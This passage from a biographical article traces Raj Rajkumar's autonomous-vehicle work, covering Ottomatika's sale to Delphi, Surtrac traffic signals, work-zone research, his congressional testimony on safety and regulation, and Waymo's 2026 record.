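Pennsylvania law allowed road tests as long as a licensed driver sat behind the wheel, and the team had tested the SRX in Pittsburgh and elsewhere in the state since 2011. On September 4, 2013, the car drove 33 miles from Cranberry to Pittsburgh's airport, merging and changing lanes in traffic. Its passengers included Bill Shuster, who chaired the House transportation committee. That November, Rajkumar testified at the committee's hearing *How Autonomous Vehicles Will Shape the Future of Surface Transportation*.

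In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Creates Practical Self-Driving Car Using Automotive-Grade Radars and Other Sensors* (2013), Rajkumar called the SRX the "holy grail of autonomous driving" because it could "do it all", and suggested that self-driving cars would start going on sale around 2020. The demonstration did not fully support these claims. It was a single trip with a safety driver, and the team reported in its own paper that in roadwork zones the car warned the driver to be ready to take over. The university later reported that the driver rarely had to intervene and that the car had never had a collision, but did not give the mileage or the number of interventions.

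### Ottomatika and the drive across the country

Rajkumar founded Ottomatika in 2013 to sell the technology his group had developed. Innovation Works, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, provided seed money. Ottomatika's first customer was Delphi Automotive, a large maker of car parts that already sold radars and crash-avoidance systems. Delphi announced an investment in November 2014, and the two companies combined its sensors with Ottomatika's software. Autocar Professional's *Delphi partners Ottomatika to develop solutions for automated driving* (2014) mentions four-way stops, highway merges and passing cyclists among the situations their system could handle.

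In the spring of 2015, an Audi with this system drove about 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York in nine days. *Carnegie Mellon Spinoff Ottomatika Acquired by Delphi* (Stokes and Walters, 2015), the university's announcement of the sale, reports that the car was in autonomous mode 99 percent of the time and passed through construction zones and varied weather. It calls the trip the longest drive by an automated vehicle in North America.

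The 99 percent figure shows that the software could drive for long stretches on real roads, a considerable achievement for a company with 11 employees. It is much weaker evidence that the software could drive without a human. If the figure refers to distance, a person drove about 34 miles, which could have been 34 takeovers of a mile each or about 600 of a hundred yards each. The figure also doesn't distinguish takeovers for convenience, such as pulling into a gas station, from those made to prevent a crash. An automated driving system has to do the whole driving task without anyone watching, at least under stated conditions, so it would have to handle the remaining 1 percent too, or detect in time that it could not and stop safely.

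Such percentages measure little. In 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon crossed the country in a minivan that steered itself 98.7 percent of the time over 2,849 miles, as the university recounted after Delphi's drive. Delphi's figure was almost the same, but the minivan only steered, and its automatic brakes and throttle came later. Twenty years of progress hardly changed the percentage, mainly because most of a cross-country drive is easy. A count of takeovers, with the reason for each and what would have happened without it, would have been more useful. Even with that count, 3,400 miles is far too short to measure how often a car would have a serious crash.

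### The sale to Delphi

Delphi's purchase of Ottomatika became public on August 4, 2015. Rajkumar left the company as part of the deal and continued his research at the university. He called the sale "a natural progression" (Conti, 2015, *Delphi buys CMU spinoff that makes self-driving car software*).

Accounts of the company differ on several points, including Rajkumar's role in founding it. Autocar Professional called him "co-founder and CEO" in 2014, but the university and Conti call him the founder, and he told Pennsylvania's lawmakers that he had founded it. None of them names another founder, so "founder" is the better-supported description.

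Some accounts date the sale to July. Carnegie Mellon University's *4 Carnegie Mellon Spinoffs Acquired by Global Companies in 2015* (2016) gives August, in line with the announcement, although the companies could have completed the deal a few days earlier. It also puts the sale "less than 18 months" after the company's creation. That can't be right if Ottomatika began in 2013, because even a company founded on the last day of that year would have been 19 months old. The university may have been counting from a later milestone, such as the start of full operations.

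Rajkumar told Conti that the sale price was confidential. Two years later, Crowe (2017), in *Delphi Buys Self-Driving Startup nuTonomy for $450M*, put it at $32 million without giving a source. Both accounts may be right, since a price can become public after a sale, but the $32 million figure is less certain than the dates.

In October 2017 Delphi agreed to buy a second self-driving software company, nuTonomy, founded by two researchers from MIT's Urban Challenge team. The price was $400 million plus up to $50 million in later payments, about 14 times what Delphi had reportedly paid for Ottomatika. NuTonomy had begun a public trial of self-driving taxis in Singapore. Fortune's *Delphi Buys Self-Driving Car Startup NuTonomy for $450 Million* noted the purchase might puzzle people in the industry, since Delphi already had Ottomatika's software. Delphi's chief technology officer, Glen De Vos,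 said both sets of software would help it bring a safe system to market sooner. The deal roughly doubled Delphi's self-driving team to about 200 people, some still in Pittsburgh.

Delphi renamed itself Aptiv that December. In 2020 it moved its self-driving work into Motional, a joint venture with the carmaker Hyundai. Ottomatika's work became part of this much larger business, but it is unclear how much of Ottomatika's code, if any, Motional's cars have used.

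## Transportation research, testimony, honors and current roles, 2012 to 2026

While he was building Ottomatika, Rajkumar also helped run one of the US Department of Transportation's University Transportation Centers, which are groups of universities that share a federal grant and a research theme. The center, T-SET (Technologies for Safe and Efficient Transportation), began in 2012 with Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania as partners. *Carnegie Mellon's Raj Rajkumar To Testify Before House Committee* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2013) names him as co-director. He then directed its successor, Mobility21, which added Ohio State University and the Community College of Allegheny County. In 2023 Carnegie Mellon won $20 million in federal funding for Safety21, which he also came to direct.

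He also directed the Metro21 Smart Cities Institute, the university's own program for applying research to city problems. In *Testimony*, Rajkumar (2019) told a House Science subcommittee how Metro21 and Mobility21 choose projects. The city of Pittsburgh, the county or the airport authority names a problem, often supplying data, and the university looks for faculty who can solve it. Such projects have used data on past fires and inspections to predict which commercial buildings are most at risk of fire, and cameras to spot early signs of landslides. Mobility21 also ran a competition for suburban and rural places, which funded over $700,000 of projects in ten communities.

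### Traffic signals without a central computer

Rajkumar's main example in that testimony was a set of traffic signals that adjust to the traffic in front of them. Rapid Flow, the Pittsburgh company that sells the system under the name Surtrac, describes a cycle that each signal repeats:

1. Cameras detect the approaching traffic.
2. A small computer at the intersection works out the best order in which to let it through.
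3. The computer tells neighboring signals what traffic to expect.
4. It sends commands to the controller, which changes the lights.

An intersection is a little like the single processor in Rajkumar's early work, because conflicting streams of traffic have to take turns. Suppose two cars are waiting on a side street and ten more will arrive on the main road in 5 seconds. The two cars need 4 seconds to clear, the ten need 20, and changing the lights takes 5. If the side street goes first, the main road gets its green light at 9 seconds and each of the ten cars waits 4 seconds, or 40 seconds in all. If the main road goes first, each of the two side-street cars waits 30 seconds, or 60 seconds in all. A signal that minimizes total waiting lets the side street go first, then notifies the next signal that the ten cars will arrive 4 seconds late.

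No central computer is involved, so each signal can react without sending its video anywhere, and the city can add intersections without overloading a control room. Rapid Flow reported these average reductions:

| Test | Travel time | Stops | Waiting time | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Liberty, June 2012 | 26% | 31% | 41% | 21% |
| Bakery Square expansion, November 2013 | 24% | 40% | 42% | 21% |

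Results varied considerably around the averages. In the 2012 test, stops fell by 53 percent at midday but only 9 percent in the evening rush.

Rajkumar told the subcommittee that the project had begun with nine intersections, now covered 150 and would reach 200 by 2020. The figure of 150 is doubtful, because a 2019 paper from JCT Consultancy, a British traffic engineering firm, lists 50 Surtrac intersections in Pittsburgh and 71 in five other places. He may have been counting every city, or including planned intersections. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported grants for 150 more intersections in Pittsburgh, which would bring the existing 50 to the 200 he projected.

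Rajkumar did not invent the signals either; the department credits them to a "Dr. Smith", the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Stephen Smith, whose company is Rapid Flow. Rajkumar called them one of Mobility21's first major applications, but the first nine were running in 2012, before Mobility21 existed. His role was to direct the centers that supported such work. A later project let people with disabilities send their location to a signal by smartphone so that it could give them enough time to cross.

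### Work zones

Roadworks are hard for a self-driving car because they make its map wrong. Lanes move overnight, cones replace painted lines, and a worker's hand signal may overrule a green light. In these situations, Rajkumar's 2011 Cadillac had warned the driver to be ready to take over.

In 2021 he began a federally funded project with Pennsylvania's transportation department, PennDOT, to show that automated cars could drive safely through work zones. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Raj Rajkumar*, Rajkumar (2021) told the state's senators that the project was the largest in its federal program. He cited 1,754 work-zone crashes in Pennsylvania in 2019, which killed 16 people.

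On January 14, 2025, he and two doctoral students, Nishad Sahu and Gregory Su, demonstrated the research to Pete Buttigieg, then in his last days as transportation secretary. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Share Work with Secretary of Transportation Pete Buttigieg* reports that the work combined detailed maps, computer perception and wireless links between the car and its surroundings. Each can make up for a weakness in the others. A map shows the normal road, cameras and other sensors can find cones, and a radio message can alert the car to a closure before its sensors can detect it. The message helps only if the road crew sends it and keeps it up to date.

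Buttigieg also saw the group's automated Cadillac CT6 and said the safety work went well beyond any system on sale. This was a visitor's impression, and the university did not report how many work zones the car had driven through or how many mistakes it had made. The demonstration is therefore evidence of what the group was working on, but little evidence of how reliable the car was.

### Human error and the proof of safety

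Rajkumar's main argument to lawmakers has been that self-driving cars would save lives. In 2017 he told a joint hearing in Pennsylvania that human error caused 94 percent of crashes. The number comes from a federal survey that recorded the last failure before each crash and assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of cases. This does not show that a computer would have prevented those crashes, because a badly designed road may have led to the driver's mistake, and computers also make mistakes.

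Philip Koopman, Rajkumar's colleague at Carnegie Mellon, is the main author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told Congress that the head of the National Transportation Safety Board had refuted the 94 percent claim. He described driverless taxis that had run over fire hoses, dragged downed power lines along a street and hit a stopped bus. He saw no evidence yet that automated driving would reduce road deaths.

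Rajkumar and Koopman agreed more about the state of the technology than about what it would achieve. Rajkumar had said in 2017 that computers could make up for drivers' distraction but would not match their experience and common sense for quite some time. But he expected deaths to fall dramatically once cars drove themselves, which Koopman called an aspiration.

Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, raised a different objection when he testified beside Rajkumar at a May 2021 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Promises and Perils* (2022). Levine pointed out that the European Union, without a single driverless car, had fewer than 19,000 road deaths in 2020, against about 42,000 in the United States. The comparison is rough, since Americans drive more, but it supports his argument that automatic braking and similar features could save many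 lives without waiting for full automation.

Rajkumar has asked for public research on proving that self-driving cars are safe since at least November 2013, when he told the U.S. House of Representatives that verifying them needed fundamental advances. Road tests alone are a slow way to prove safety. Koopman put the death rate for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were that dangerous, its chance of driving N million miles without a death would be about e^(−N/100), which falls to 5 percent only at about 300 million miles. With Rajkumar's figure of one death per 80 million miles, the distance is 240 million miles. After a significant change to the software, it is unclear how much of the old mileage still counts.

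Rajkumar said companies had every incentive to make self-driving cars safe, because customers would not buy cars they did not trust. When the committee's chairman asked whether the industry could be trusted to police itself, Levine answered "No." Koopman thought investors' deadlines pushed companies to cut corners. Their doubts seem justified, because buyers can't easily compare cars on something as rare as a fatal crash, and pedestrians don't choose the cars.

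### Rules, China and jobs

In 2013 Rajkumar told Congress that a human must stay in the driver's seat for the foreseeable future, even in a car that could drive itself. This was much more cautious than his "holy grail" remark about the Cadillac that autumn. By June 2021 he wanted Pennsylvania to set conditions for driverless tests. Arizona, California, Michigan and Nevada already issued permits, and he warned that the industry would move there if Pennsylvania didn't act.

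He has more consistently asked for rules that can change. In 2017 he said lawmakers should be able to relax restrictions as the technology proved itself and tighten them if crashes became more frequent than expected. At the 2021 House hearing he asked for one national framework, reviewed about once a year, because companies could not build to 50 different standards. He cited the requirement for side mirrors as an outdated rule, since small cameras could replace them. When Representative Kelly Armstrong doubted that Washington could move so fast, Rajkumar replied that a transportation secretary had already proposed yearly reviews. He added that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, needed more money and more technical experts.

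Levine and Koopman both feared that a national law would take away states' powers before federal protections existed. Rajkumar partly addressed this concern when he answered a later question, endorsing state experimentation but leaving the federal government free to override states once the technology was proven. Koopman also wanted federal law, in the meantime, to require companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, including the one he had written.

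At the 2021 hearing, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers asked each of the three witnesses whether China would take advantage if the United States failed to lead. Rajkumar said yes. Greg Regan, who heads the transportation department of the AFL-CIO union federation, said not necessarily, and Levine said no, because America was ahead. Rajkumar cited plans by the Chinese company Baidu for thousands of driverless taxis. He also cited a two-hour video of a driverless car in light Sunday traffic, the longest he had seen from any country, though such a video is poor evidence of a lead because companies choose which drives to publish.

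He also valued the market at $7 trillion a year, a forecast that the chipmaker Intel published while it was buying the self-driving company Mobileye. Four years earlier, his own "conservative" estimate had been several hundred billion dollars. He and Koopman contradicted each other on regulation. Rajkumar thought lax rules helped Chinese companies, while Koopman said that foreign competitors faced stricter rules at home than American companies did and would therefore get ahead on safety.

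Regan was mainly concerned about jobs. He cited reports that automation could displace as many as 3 million commercial drivers or fundamentally change their work, and he wanted a trained human driver in every commercial passenger vehicle. He added that without rules requiring American manufacturing, the factories could go to China regardless of where the cars were driven. Rajkumar expected truck and bus drivers to keep their jobs for a very long time because they do much more than drive. He agreed that unions should take part in the research, and Carnegie Mellon was then planning a research project with transit unions.

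Rajkumar was most hopeful about what self-driving cars could do for people who cannot drive. In 2021 he said that more than 6 million Americans were legally blind and more than a million had physical disabilities. He probably swapped the two figures, since in 2017 he had given 1.5 million for legal blindness and more than 5 million for physical disabilities.

### Driver assistance and its labels

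The car industry sorts automation into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 4 it drives itself under stated conditions, with nobody watching. At Level 5 it can go anywhere a licensed driver could. Rajkumar told the House in 2021 that every system on sale was Level 2 and that Level 5 was at least five years away, perhaps much longer.

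Rajkumar accused "at least one car company" of mislabeling what it sold. He did not name the company, but the committee had been discussing Tesla and the name "Autopilot". He argued that people who believe such claims may stop watching the road and die, and that people who see through them may lose trust in the whole industry. He wanted NHTSA to act against misleading companies and the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the law on false advertising. He also warned buyers that the carmaker's contract very likely made them responsible even when the software was at fault.

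Rajkumar proposed driver monitoring as a technical remedy. A camera above the steering wheel checks for closed eyes or a drooping head. If it detects either, the car sounds an alert, and if the driver does not respond, it slows down, turns on its flashers, pulls over and stops. Levine and Koopman also supported monitoring. But Rajkumar expected Level 2 and Level 3 features to reduce deaths, whereas Koopman regarded automated steering as a convenience with no proven safety benefit. Koopman credited the safety gains to separate features such as automatic emergency braking, which help only when a crash is near and leave the driving to the person.

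Rajkumar had a stake in these debates. General Motors had supported his research since 2000, he had sold Ottomatika to a car-parts maker, and federal grants paid for the centers he led. He mentioned GM's support to Congress in 2013 and Ottomatika to Pennsylvania's lawmakers in 2017 and 2021. In his spoken introduction to the House in May 2021, he called himself an academic researcher and educator. These interests are a reason to be more careful with his claims about market size, foreign competition and the need for research money. They don't make his arguments wrong, and his complaints about labeling did not favor the industry.

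### Comments to the press

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rajkumar told USA Today that the car's lidar should have detected her long before it hit her, according to a press list on his Carnegie Mellon University profile. Federal investigators later found that the car's sensors did detect her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

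In his best-known remark on Tesla from 2022, Rajkumar told Reuters that the company was clearly cutting costs by closing an office and laying off staff who worked on Autopilot. He blamed a shutdown in Shanghai, raw materials and supply problems.

### Waymo in November 2026

At the 2021 hearing Rajkumar said there were "no fully autonomous vehicles on the entire planet". He meant Level 5 vehicles. Waymo's cars are Level 4, since they drive only in places and conditions the company has chosen. Even so, his remark is now dated as a description of daily life. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver near Phoenix in 2021, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Rajkumar had thought the near-term business case for such taxis was unclear and expected privately owned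 cars to benefit first. Waymo's ridership establishes that there is demand for robotaxis, but not that they are profitable.

Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Koopman had told Congress in 2023 that no independently vetted data showed automated driving to be safer. Waymo's analysis of its own cars isn't independent, but it supports Rajkumar's hope that computers would crash less. It doesn't establish that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. By the calculation above, 270 million miles would be about enough to show that, and only if nobody had died.

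Driverless cars still had trouble with roadworks. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Driverless cars can have a low rate of injury crashes and still fail seriously in unusual places. A radio warning of the kind Rajkumar's group has studied might help at a freeway closure.

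### Honors and current posts

Most of Rajkumar's major honors are for real-time computing. The highest is the Simon Ramo Medal, which he shared with Lehoczky and Sha. Its citation covers standardization and practice as well as theory (Moone, 2016, *Sha Receives Simon Ramo Medal*).

| Honor | Year | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding Technical Achievement and Leadership Award, IEEE real-time systems committee | 2009 | Usual date; the university's profile gives none |
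| IEEE Fellow | 2012 | Usual date; the university's profile gives none |
| IEEE Simon Ramo Medal | 2016 | Award announcement |
| National Academy of Inventors | 2016 | Usual date; missing from the university's profile |
| Test-of-Time Award for *Priority Inheritance Protocols* | 2020 | Award announcement |
| Distinguished Engineer, Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Not known | The university's profile gives none |

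The undated Carnegie Mellon University profile also mentions a Carnegie Science Award and the university's Steven J. Fenves Award. The National Academy of Inventors entry is the least certain of the six.

Sources disagree about his current posts. That page lists him as director of Metro21, Mobility21 and T-SET at the same time, and as co-director of the GM laboratory. His other university profile still lists Metro21 and Mobility21, although it links to news from 2025. It also lists an article on cactus fiber, evidently by a namesake. The university's account of Buttigieg's visit has a date and is more reliable. It lists him as director of Safety21 and George Westinghouse Professor in Electrical and Computer Engineering, the best-supported titles for December 2026. The professorship is more likely to be current, since a center can change directors during a grant.
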